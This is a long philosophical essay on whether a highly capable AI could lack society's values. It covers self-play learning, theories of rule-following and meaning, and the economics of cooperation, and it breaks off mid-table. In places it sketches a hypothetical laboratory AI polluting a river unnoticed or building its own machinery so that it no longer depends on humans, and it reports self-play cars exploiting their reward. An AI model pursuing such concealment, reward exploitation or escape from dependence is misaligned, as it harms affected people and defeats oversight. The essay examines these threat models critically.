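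Heylighen's own account of biology suggests something similar. Natural selection applies one criterion, fitness, and on his account it produced the whole hierarchy of selectors. But the animals it produced pursue sweetness, warmth and company for their own sake, rather than fitness. An AI trained only on battery density might likewise come to value tidy furnaces for their own sake. It would then be a poor example of a single-goal agent, but it would be just as asocial.

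A defender of Heylighen can fairly say that chess is too easy a test, because the rules are exact, the result is never in dispute, and a program can easily play itself all day. Heylighen accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess. His doubts are about markets, societies and the weather. The laboratory AI cannot ruin a million furnaces to learn which experiments to avoid. This defence leaves a narrower claim, that in an open world an agent could not learn enough filters from its own goal with any practical amount of time and resources.

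### Learning without human data since 2025

Recent work has moved some way from chess towards that open world. In Stratego, a board wargame, players cannot see which pieces they are facing, so a program has to plan around what it doesn't know. Expensive earlier attempts had fallen short of the best humans. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reached a vastly superhuman level for a few thousand dollars, without learning from human games.

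Driving is a harder case, because drivers have to fit in with each other. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers from scratch by self-play. The reward was +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. With no human driving to copy, the drivers learned to reach their destinations and seldom hit each other. When placed in recorded human traffic, however, they caused a collision in 2.1% of tests. They drove very fast and threaded through narrow gaps.

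The team then trained a rough imitation model on 30 minutes of human driving and penalised new learners for straying far from its behaviour. Collisions caused by the learners fell to about 0.7%. The learners also kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions. Severe crashes became rarer too. Of the collisions caused by drivers trained with human data, 2.0% exceeded 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for the pure self-play drivers.

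This result helps to separate two things that Heylighen treats as one. The self-play drivers could already tell what mattered for crossing a junction, but they lacked a sense of what other drivers expect. Half an hour of human driving gave them something close to a society-derived standard, though their basic competence did not depend on it. The evidence is limited because the tests took place in simulation, the recorded humans could not react, and the roads, starting positions and destinations all came from real traffic.

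Other driving systems show similarly mixed results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes cars that learned on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without human driving data. They negotiated intersections without collisions, but they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other cars cooperating. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports the best results to date on a real-world driving benchmark for a system that works from images and had no human trajectories to copy.

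Designers can also put their own sense of what matters into the reward. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system that *SHRED* (2026) treats as its closest precedent, trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians without demonstrations. But Cornelisse and colleagues point out that it needed nine separately tuned reward terms to drive naturally. *SHRED* also uses no demonstrations, but it gives each type of road user its own rewards. A system can therefore learn without human examples and still depend on a good deal of human judgement about what to score.

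In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model set itself programming tasks and solve them, and checked its answers by running the code. The model earned nothing for proposing a task that it always or never solved. For any other task, the reward for proposing it was one minus the model's success rate, so a task it solved a quarter of the time earned 0.75. This rule is a one-line filter for which tasks are worth studying. The method matched or beat rivals trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples.

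The "zero" in the title refers only to this further training. The models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had already learned from huge amounts of human text. Larger models gained more, with coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. *SPIRAL* (2025) also improved the reasoning of existing language models by having them play competitive language games against themselves. Both results show that self-play can add a great deal to a system that has already learned from people, but neither shows that a system could learn to reason broadly without that earlier learning.

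At least one company is pursuing the more radical possibility. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning that it rejects the large language model as a starting point. Investors valued it at $5 billion in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). This shows that serious people think the approach is worth trying, which is some evidence that it isn't hopeless, but a working system would be much stronger evidence.

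### The cost of serving every goal

A weaker claim still holds, which is that specializing in one goal is more efficient. An agent that could serve any goal equally well would need to know about everything that might matter to any of them, and most of that knowledge would be useless for the goal it actually had. It takes less effort to learn habits that suit one goal and ignore the rest. The agent learns these habits once, in training, and can then act quickly without working out each plan from scratch.

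An agent's goal can be changed, but its filters then have to be learned again, because the habits it learned for one goal may be useless for another. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. Even within chess, an engineer could not make AlphaZero an expert at losing by reversing the sign of $v$, because $v$ predicts what happens when both sides are trying to win.

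Real systems therefore fall somewhere between a perfectly general planner and a bundle of habits, and their abilities fit some goals better than others. This counts against the idea that one could replace any trained AI's goal without making it less capable. It doesn't contradict Bostrom's thesis, because a capable agent could be trained for a given goal from the start. It also doesn't favour society's values in particular, because the easiest goals to train for are those with quick and reliable feedback, such as energy density, which can be measured with an instrument, unlike kindness.

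### What is left of the argument

The claim that asocial agents are conceivable, one of the four claims about them, still stands. The frame problem limits what an agent can compute, but it doesn't make the description of an asocial agent contradictory. AlphaZero is a small working example of skill without society's values. Heylighen himself warns that AI agents selected for their ability to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with human ones, which would make little sense if every intelligent agent had to have human values.

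Agents trained without human data have succeeded in games and driving, where a simulator supplies endless practice. Practice is harder to get without a simulator, which is a real obstacle to building a broadly capable asocial agent, though nobody has shown that it is insurmountable. Heylighen's argument is strongest against the claim that likely training methods would produce such an agent. Human text is an easy source of filters for almost any task, so developers have good reason to start with it, and whatever values come with the filters will be there from the beginning. The argument is much weaker against the claim that an asocial agent would stay asocial as it grew more capable, because with more experience of its own it would have less need to borrow anyone else's sense of what matters.

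## Whether achievement exists only where others recognise it

Heylighen's argument is about what an agent needs to choose well, while another social objection is about what words like "intelligent", "achieve" and "think" mean. These words may resemble "famous", which nobody can be without other people. If so, a capable agent outside society would be a contradiction. The objection has three versions, which concern standards of intelligence, social status and, most ambitiously, thought itself.

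### Who decides what counts as intelligent

The argument from standards can be put like this:

1. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to judge it good.
2. The standards for that judgement come from a society.
3. So an agent can be intelligent only by some society's standards.
4. Therefore, an agent without society's values could not be intelligent.

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls a teacher cruel, for example, reports how the teacher behaves and condemns it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hold that "intelligence" is thick, like "health" and "well-being", and they support this by comparing definitions of human-level AI. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Another test requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested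 that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee. A trading program might pass the investment test but be unable to make coffee. No experiment could show which test is right, because people who disagree about the tests disagree about which work matters.

The philosopher Tim Crane goes further in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026). He thinks intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to find. People think intelligently or unintelligently, much as they drive carefully or carelessly, and the judgement depends on the context. Someone who is poor at logic may be superb at handling others, and people ordinarily call that intelligence too. Crane concludes that there is no single scale on which to rank people, machines and animals, so there is no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence.

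Crane's conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow. Suppose three agents have scores out of ten for chemistry, planning and persuasion. A scores 9, 8 and 9, B scores 3, 4 and 2, and C scores 5, 2 and 6. Whether B or C is better depends on how much weight planning gets. But A beats them both on any weighting, so it can be far ahead of the others even if no scale ranks everyone. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects ranking all intelligent beings along one line, yet allows that a system could fail at seemingly obvious tasks and still have outstanding general intelligence. Crane's argument does show that anyone who predicts superintelligence should say which tasks they have in mind.

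Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticise AI researchers for picturing intelligence as something a lone individual has. Most tests score a single model that has nobody to consult or bargain with. Bostrom is a partial exception, since he allows that firms, countries and humanity as a whole can be intelligent. On this view, the intelligent thing in the battery laboratory may be the whole arrangement of AI, chemists, suppliers and reviewers. That could well be the best description of how the batteries get made, but we can't infer what each member wants from what the group can do. A hospital can be excellent at surgery even if one of its anaesthetists doesn't care about the patients.

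They most directly challenge what they call the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent happens to have. The thesis separates skill at reaching goals from skill at judging which goals are worth reaching. They would rather leave room for a conception of intelligence that includes judging goals, so that a machine might question or resist its assignment. On that conception, the battery AI would be only partly intelligent, because it never considers whether a denser cell is worth a poisoned river. Their interest here is political, in that they want more people to have a say in what developers build. They do not claim that an asocial agent is impossible.

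"Weed", like "intelligent", is an evaluative word. Whether a plant is a weed depends on what gardeners want, so Japanese knotweed wouldn't be a weed in a country where people liked it, though it would still grow through tarmac. A plant also doesn't need to share gardeners' preferences to be a weed. Similarly, a society can set the standard for intelligence without every intelligent agent holding that standard, and an agent that people refuse to call intelligent may make batteries just as well. So even if intelligence is always relative to some society's standards, we can't infer anything about the agent's own values from that.

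### Achievements that other people confer

The argument from status begins with the things that people achieve, not with the word for the ability:

1. A recognised discovery, a prize, a fortune and an office exist only because people accept them as such.
2. An agent cannot supply this acceptance for itself.
3. So an agent that nobody recognised would have none of these things.
4. Therefore, a highly capable agent has to belong to a society.

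Searle's *Social Ontology* (2006) explains how acceptance can create facts. He separates facts that could hold even if conscious beings had never existed, such as the pull between the earth and the moon, from facts that depend on people's attitudes. A knife cuts because of its shape, but a twenty-dollar bill buys groceries only because people accept it as money. Searle imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. At first, the wall's height stops people from crossing. After the wall crumbles to a line of stones, the line still stops them because they accept it as a boundary they must not cross.

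Searle's formula for such cases is "X counts as Y in context C". Certain noises count as an English sentence, saying the sentence counts as making a promise, and the promise may count as entering a contract. The results carry rights and duties, and they are not matters of opinion, since someone who thinks a twenty is a fifty is mistaken. Much of what the laboratory AI depends on is of this kind. Its budget is a number in a bank's records, and its claim to next month's nickel comes from a contract.

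However, a status depends on acceptance by the people who deal with its holder, and much less on the holder's own attitude, so someone cynical about the office can still be mayor. According to Searle, recognising something as a right or obligation means recognising a reason for action that does not depend on one's desires. An asocial agent would recognise no such reason and would use the line of stones only to predict when the neighbours would get angry. If all the villagers thought like this, the boundary would probably not last, so institutions may well need some members who have society's values, though not every member has to have them.

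The psychologist Csikszentmihalyi (1997), in *Creativity and the Evolution of Culture*, applies a similar idea to creative work. He distinguishes the person who produces something new, the "domain" of existing rules and knowledge that it alters, and the "field" of people who decide what enters the domain. He had followed a group of young artists in Chicago and found that the women at art school showed at least as much creative potential as the men. Twenty years later, several of the men but none of the women had won outstanding recognition. He inferred that creativity does not happen inside one person's head. He says a work may be original but is not creative until a field has validated it. By his account, Van Gogh's canvases became creative only when later artists, critics and collectors saw them by new criteria.

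*TRIZ*, an online course on creative problem-solving, reports that the sociologist Augustine Brannigan made the same kind of claim about science. In his view, Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas became contributions to genetics only in 1900, when William Bateson and others looking for a mechanism of inheritance saw what the experiments implied.

Csikszentmihalyi defines creativity as something that changes the culture, so by his definition Van Gogh would not have been creative if nobody had recognised his work, although he dismisses that question as "too metaphysical" for science. Mendel's finding did not depend on recognition in this way. About three-quarters of his second generation of peas were round, and they would have been even if nobody had ever read his paper. It is harder to find a similar fact about the merit of a painting, which may consist largely in how people respond to it.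 Even so, the study of the art students relies on a measure of potential that the art world had not rewarded, because otherwise there would have been no evidence that the field had overlooked anybody.

His model also supports the social objection less than one might expect. He says that no personal characteristic is sufficient for creativity and that probably none is necessary. Unimaginative scientists have made great contributions by accident. If the field decides what is creative, the motives behind a work do not matter, and an asocial agent would be creative as soon as the field took up its work.

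### Effects that do not wait for acclaim

The usual reply to the argument from status is that an achievement can be either a status or an effect. The laboratory AI's patent is a status, while the extra charge in the cell is an effect that will move a car even if no journal accepts the measurements. Bostrom's thesis and the fears based on it concern agents that bring about effects.

Mathematics is a harder case than batteries, because a theorem doesn't move anything, and people often speak as if a proof were whatever mathematicians accept as one. A result that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026 helps to separate what depends on acceptance from what doesn't. It concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Since 1965 the standard method has needed about $N \log N$ operations for $N$ samples, and nobody knew whether the logarithm was necessary. Maier (2026), in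 *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes the answer. It applies to circuits in which each gate forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available, and the cost is the number of gates. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small,

$$c\,N(\log N)^{1/2} \;\le\; \text{gates needed} \;\le\; C_\varepsilon\,N(\log N)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$$

where $c$ and $C_\varepsilon$ are constants that do not depend on $N$. Roughly speaking, half of the logarithm was necessary.

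The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan had rebuilt it on a single computer in about four hours and found no unfinished steps or added axioms. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, the check failed. No specialist had published a review at that point, but the theorem was still correct, and it would have been correct even if Ikesan had not checked it.

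The theorem's importance, however, depends on the purpose. With a million samples, the logarithm is about 20, and 20 divided by its square root is about 4.5. Ignoring constant factors, the best possible circuit would therefore need only a fourth or a fifth as many gates as the old method. The circuit model also ignores the work of moving data and using memory, which dominates in real machines. Maier therefore expects hospital scanners and audio software to keep the old method, and for such uses the theorem is nearly worthless. It is a landmark in complexity theory, where researchers had been trying since the 1970s to prove that any explicit transformation of this type needs more than a constant number of gates per sample. Importance does depend on what somebody wants, as the social objection says, but that somebody could be the agent itself, if it had a great many signals to transform and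 cheap gates to do it with.

A field's judgement can also be wrong for a long time. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes a number of steps that grows roughly as $n^{\omega}$. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that, over the decades, colleagues often told him with extreme confidence that $\omega$ was 2. OpenAI has now proved that it is 9/4. Those colleagues were guessing, and no journal had certified the guess, but accepted proofs have also been wrong. For eleven years mathematicians credited Alfred Kempe with having proved the four-colour theorem, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in his 1879 proof that showed he had not.

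The Riemann hypothesis is a case where the achievement came before the recognition. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced an AI-generated proof of it. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), he posted it on his own website as computer-checkable code, with no research paper. The hypothesis carries a million-dollar prize, which may be years away. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, wait at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians, and the institute alone decides whether it has done so. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published two weeks after the announcement, acknowledges that a computer has verified the proof, but adds that the principles behind the prize concern both correctness and "the broad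 acceptance that flows from understanding".

An agent that wanted the prize for its own sake would have to wait for mathematicians to accept its work. So would an agent that wanted the million dollars to buy furnaces. Status can therefore matter in practice even to an agent that cares only about effects. This gives the agent a reason to deal with people, but it doesn't show what the agent must value.

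### Whether thought needs a community

A sceptic can press the point about proof further. A string of symbols counts as a proof in Lean only under rules that people wrote. Once they have fixed the rules, it seems not to be up to anyone whether a given string follows them. But something has to make it true that a string follows a rule, and a line of thinkers since Hegel has held that this something is social. Their argument, put together from several of them, is the most radical of the three:

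1. To think is to use concepts, which a thinker can apply correctly or incorrectly.
2. Without a community, nothing would make an application correct or incorrect.
3. So a being that had never belonged to a community could not think, or act for reasons.
4. Therefore, there could be no asocial agent, capable or otherwise.

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagines a pupil who has learned to write out the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The teacher asks him to continue past 1000, and he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. Pointing to the earlier examples won't help, since they fit his version too, and neither will giving him a formula if he can interpret it in his own way. Wittgenstein answers that following a rule is a practice, in which people train one another and correct one another's mistakes. Someone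 can think they are following a rule without following it. If a person made up a private sign for a sensation and could check their use of it only against their own impression, they could not distinguish using it correctly from seeming to, and it would make no sense to call their use "right".

Saul Kripke sharpened this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines an odd operation, "quus":

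$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum that this person has ever done fits both plus and quus. When they answer 125 to 68 + 57, Kripke asks what makes that the right answer, given what they meant by "plus" before. How they are disposed to answer doesn't settle it, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Nor does a calculating machine, because machines break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designers intended. Kripke finds no fact about the individual that settles it. His solution, drawn from Wittgenstein, is that we say people mean plus when their answers agree with ours often enough.

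The philosophers Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker objected that this misreads Wittgenstein, whose account requires a regular practice but not more than one person to carry it on. The solution also faces the same doubt it was meant to answer, since a community has only ever done a finite number of sums, and one can ask whether it meant plus or quus just as one can ask this of an individual. And if agreement made answers right, the whole community could never be wrong, which is the same problem the private sign raises for one person.

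Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, notably in *Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991). When a child learns to respond to a table, the response has many causes, including the table, the light that reaches the child's eyes and the firing of nerves. Something must determine that the child's thought is about the table. Davidson suggests that a second person does this by responding both to the table and to the child's response, which makes the table the common cause of their responses. He called this triangulation. It also allows for error, because the two may respond differently where they previously responded alike, and by talking to each other they can come to understand that one of them is wrong.

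Critics have asked why an agent could not learn from the world that its beliefs can be false. The laboratory AI expects a cell to store 300 watt-hours per kilogram, and the meter reads 250. It also has a camera and a set of scales, which respond to the same cell in different ways. Davidson would say that an agent can adjust to a surprise, as a dog does, without grasping that its earlier belief was false. That may be so, but it is not obvious why another creature's disagreement should give an agent the idea of falsehood if an unexpected meter reading cannot.

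The idea of recognition comes from G. W. F. Hegel, whose *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) argues that a self-conscious being exists as such only when another such being acknowledges it. Hegel imagines two of them fighting for acknowledgement until one submits and becomes the other's bondsman. The bondsman's acknowledgement is no use to the lord, who doesn't respect his judgement, so recognition has to be mutual.

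Robert Brandom turned this into a theory of meaning in *Making It Explicit* (1994). A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things, but it isn't claiming that they are red, because it doesn't know what follows from that claim or what would rule it out. Someone who asserts something takes on a commitment, others may demand reasons for it, and each speaker keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to. The laboratory AI can choose to report that an electrode is copper, but it can't choose what that report commits it to, such as that the electrode conducts electricity. Brandom thinks a commitment can bind a speaker only if others have the authority to hold the speaker to it, and they have that authority because the speaker recognises them as able to judge.

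If some argument of this kind is right and the laboratory AI has never belonged to a community, then it does not strictly believe anything about batteries. It still has internal states that vary with the properties of the cell and control the furnace, and these function as beliefs would. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept this, since Bostrom already allowed for minds in which nothing corresponds to a belief or a desire. They would then have to treat words like "goal" and "expects" as a convenient way of describing what such a machine will do, but most predictions about it require no more than that.

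### Whether other AIs would be enough

These arguments don't require the community to be human. Wittgenstein's argument requires a practice of correction, Davidson's requires a second creature, and Brandom's requires scorekeepers. Other machines could in principle provide all three.

Something like a machine audience for mathematics already exists. David Harvey helped devise the 2021 algorithm for multiplying large whole numbers, which many experts believed was as fast as possible. When an OpenAI model produced a faster one, he was among the few people equipped to follow it. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), Harvey says that he tried to read the paper and soon gave up. He then asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to explain it, and after two weeks of hard work he had understood only a small fraction. The model read the whole paper in a few minutes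 and found the exposition perfectly clear. Harvey defends saying that the model "understands" the paper because it correctly answers all kinds of questions about fiddly details, which is how he would judge a human colleague. That is a reasonable defence on Brandom's theory, which holds that understanding is mostly a matter of answering for what one says.

Harvey expects that thousands of copies of such models have reached the same verdict on the paper. How much their agreement counts depends on how independent they are. Wittgenstein describes a man who buys several copies of the morning newspaper to make sure that what it says is true. Copies of one model may likewise share blind spots, so their agreement might be no better than a single opinion. Models from rival companies, with different training, could better correct one another. But all these models learned their concepts from human writing,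 so today's systems are at most a branch of the human community, not a separate one. Still, the example makes it easier to imagine a community of machines with its own standards of what is clear and what needs saying.

### Sharing a language without sharing ends

Suppose, finally, that an agent can think only if it has belonged to a community that includes human beings. It would have to share a good deal with them, including roughly how they use words like "copper" and "therefore", and it would have to treat their corrections as relevant. It is much less clear that it would need to want what they want. Opposing lawyers recognise each other as competent and hold each other to what they say, yet they want opposite verdicts. A swindler can keep careful track of promises without caring about keeping his own.

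Davidson thought that the requirement did extend to values. In the lecture *Expressing Evaluations* he argued that we can make sense of other people's desires only against a background of desires that we largely share with them. His argument has some merit, since a creature whose every preference baffled us might not seem to us to have preferences at all. But anyone can see why the laboratory AI wants nickel, money, working furnaces and accurate meters. Its instrumental goals would overlap with ours enough for us to interpret it, even if nobody shared its only final goal.

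Brandom's account leaves a smaller problem for the asocial agent. If being bound by a norm means more than finding it useful, then a speaker must accept at least some standards for their own sake, such as defending or withdrawing what one asserts. The agent would have learned those standards from its community, so it would hold a society-derived value. Strictly speaking, an asocial agent that could talk would then be impossible. But this value is very thin, since an agent could scrupulously follow the rule that its calculations must follow from its premises while calculating how much waste it could put in the river before anybody noticed.

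## How far an agent needs other people's cooperation to succeed

Even if the laboratory AI can do without recognition, it still needs others to supply its nickel. The causal form of the social objection is that large accomplishments take knowledge, labour, trust and trade on a scale that only a society can supply, so an agent that cared nothing for society would not get far. Much evidence supports the premise, but whether the conclusion follows depends on what a society requires in return for its help.

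### Knowledge that nobody works out alone

In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain with two ships to look for the North West Passage. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) treats the expedition's fate as a natural experiment. No earlier British polar expedition had been better equipped than Franklin's, which had a picked crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Arctic, and when food ran short the men set off on foot. All of them died of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit, whose name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", had lived there for almost a thousand years.

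The sailors were presumably as clever as the Netsilik and had two years to think, but they had a lot to work out. The best winter clothes came from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is just thick enough. To catch a seal, a hunter had to find its breathing hole under the snow, lay a bit of down over the opening and stand still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Driftwood makes a weak bow unless the maker lashes sinew to the back, because wood resists squeezing better than stretching. Roald Amundsen, who wintered on the island in 1903 and 1904, asked the Netsilik to teach him. He and his crew survived and completed the passage.

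Groups can lose such knowledge too. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older members of an isolated Inuit group in northwest Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, fish spears and bows but could not make them, and went without them for about forty years. When migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back around 1862, the group adopted them at once, and its numbers grew.

Boyd and colleagues add that people often do not know why their practices work. Cooks in parts of the Americas traditionally put wood ash in maize meal. The ash releases a vitamin that prevents pellagra, a serious disease, but a cook might explain it only as custom. A newcomer who skipped every step that nobody could justify would leave out the ash and lose its protection.

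This is strong evidence that human ability is largely collective, but it concerns knowledge rather than values. Amundsen later used the skills he learned from the Netsilik Inuit to beat Scott to the South Pole, but he did not learn that ambition from them. He needed them to tolerate and teach him, which an asocial visitor with good manners could also have arranged. Such a visitor would even have a reason to copy the use of ash, if old customs are usually useful.

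### Chollet on brilliant people

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, drew a stronger conclusion in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which argued against the idea that an AI could repeatedly redesign itself and soon leave humanity behind. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape", he wrote. He thought that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does now. His evidence was that people with very high IQs generally don't solve the great open problems or gain exceptional control over their surroundings, as he would expect if brains were what mattered. Chollet concluded that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, so the surroundings of a better brain would soon limit what it could do.

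Aaronson countered by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. These examples show that individuals differ enormously in what they achieve, but all three inherited centuries of mathematics, so they don't show what a brain can do without a culture.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His best point is that human brains vary so little that we can infer little from the gap between an average person and a genius about what a much bigger gap would do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's, and it did not run ten thousand times faster. Similarly, it would have been a mistake to infer that no primate would ever reach the Moon because the smartest chimpanzees build no rockets.

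Yudkowsky also gives two examples of an individual beating a collective. AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, played itself for three days and surpassed the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over many generations. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who conferred on an online forum, guided by four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this to show how badly human minds combine, because people can convey so little to each other through speech.

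These examples undermine the claim that an individual can never outdo a collective, but winning a board game doesn't depend on supply chains. Kasparov needed nothing from his opponents except their moves. Yudkowsky responds to the point about supply chains by arguing that an agent clever enough to design proteins to order could build its own molecular machinery and would then hardly need the human economy. That may be true, but the agent would still have to get the first proteins made, and it would depend on whoever owned the equipment until its own machinery worked.

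Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a more careful version of Chollet's point. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the intelligence of the people who lived between Alice's time and his, and from living among millions of others who can coordinate by phone and bank transfer. Within one society, she thinks, intelligence makes much less difference. Someone twice as clever as everybody else gets a larger share of the same technology, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help.

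Grace allows an exception. Suppose that mathematical problems come in grades of difficulty, and that several people can solve a grade 9 but nobody can solve a grade 10. Then human society can't solve a grade 10 either, and the first AI to do so overtakes the best mathematician and society at the same moment. An AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have been unable to prove since 1859, would be an example. Developing a better battery is more like the Manhattan Project, because however good the idea is, somebody has to mix the electrode, fire it, assemble a few hundred cells and wait while they charge and discharge.

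An AI might also miss some of what people inherit. It can read the internet, but people also learn by living alongside each other, and some knowledge is built into objects. The owner of a factory benefits from its designers' work even if no document explains it. Grace nevertheless guesses that AI systems will be better than people both at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If she is right, the collective nature of human success is not a reason to expect machines to stay weak.

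### Intelligence as something social

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. They say language let knowledge accumulate, while writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. They expect AI to continue this pattern, with billions of people working alongside hundreds of billions of AI agents, and think the familiar picture of one enormous mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong.

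Their most interesting evidence comes from single models. Evans and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, "reasoning" models that write out a long chain of steps before answering. They report that these models do well on hard problems partly because they simulate a debate between different points of view, with objections and checks on each other's work. They tested this by strengthening the conversational pattern and concluded that it helped cause the models' greater accuracy. Nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves, but the arguing increases when reinforcement learning rewards a model only for right answers.

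This supports the idea that good reasoning involves disagreement. It gives much less support to the idea that a good reasoner needs society's values, since the reward was for accuracy alone and a single model generated every voice in the "society". The model had learned from human text what an argument looks like, so the result doesn't show that a mind could have invented debate without such examples. Evans and colleagues also observe that a courtroom works because somebody fills the roles of judge, attorney and jury, and that who fills them matters less than whether they can do the job. An asocial agent could fill such a role if it had enough reason to follow the rules.

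They insist that humans remain part of these systems. This is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, since they want AI systems and people to check each other as branches of government do. Their claim doesn't show that the systems would stop working without people.

### Serving values one does not share

An agent can serve what other people value purely as a means to its own ends, just as a vegetarian accountant can keep excellent books for a butcher. If car makers will pay more for battery cells that contain no cobalt, the laboratory AI has a reason to remove the cobalt, whether or not it cares about conditions in the mines. It needs an accurate picture of what buyers want, but it doesn't need to want them to have it for their sake.

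Modern economies already accommodate agents of roughly this sort. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law lets corporations own property and make contracts, although corporations are not human and their goals are not quite anyone's. Grace observes that even particularly evil people do nothing very objectionable most of the time, because it isn't in their interests. She suspects that incentives would restrain fewer of the possible value systems if the agent were more capable.

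An asocial agent is harder to trust. Grace notes that people who can't verify an AI's values have a reason to prefer a worker they understand, even a less able one. Their suspicion would be correct if the AI were asocial, and a buyer who knew this would demand inspections or a lower price. A rival AI that valued honesty for its own sake would be cheaper to deal with, if it could prove that it did. An asocial agent can narrow the gap by posting a deposit, opening its records to auditors or building up a long record of paid invoices, all of which give others reason to trust its incentives rather than its character.

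### When cooperation pays

How much weight can incentives bear? Suppose that the laboratory AI and a nickel supplier do business every month. The supplier can ship the agreed grade or a poorer one, and the AI can pay in full or invent a reason to pay less. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and for each side it has four possible payoffs:

- $R$, the reward when both deal honestly
- $T$, the temptation, which a side gets by cheating an honest partner
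- $P$, the punishment, when both cheat or dealings have broken down
- $S$, the sucker's payoff, for the honest side when the other cheats

The payoffs satisfy $T > R > P > S$, so in a single exchange each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Repeated exchanges can change that, because a side that cheats in one may do worse in later ones.

The size of that loss depends on the discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next month's payoff counts compared with this month's. The discount factor can reflect impatience. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres, 2023) treats it as the probability that the dealings continue for another round, in which case they last $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds on average.

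Suppose now that the supplier retaliates permanently. It deals honestly until the AI cheats, and never deals honestly with it again. If the AI always cooperates, it receives $R$ every month, and the total, discounted to the present, is

$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}$$

If it cheats now, it gets $T$ once and then $P$ every month from the next one on:

$$T + \delta P + \delta^2 P + \dots = T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

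Cooperation is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ gives $R \ge (1-\delta)T + \delta P$, and rearranging gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

The top of the fraction is what the AI gains from cheating once, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls afterwards, from $T$ to $P$. The condition contains no term for goodwill, so an asocial agent can meet it as easily as any other agent.

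With $T=5$, $R=3$ and $P=1$, the threshold is $(5-3)/(5-1) = 0.5$. But $P$ is what the AI gets once nobody will deal with it, so $P$ might rise to 2.5 if the AI finds a way to recover nickel from scrap.

| Payoff without partners ($P$) | Lowest $\delta$ that sustains cooperation | Average number of rounds at that $\delta$ | Lowest $\delta$ if the partner is as likely as not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
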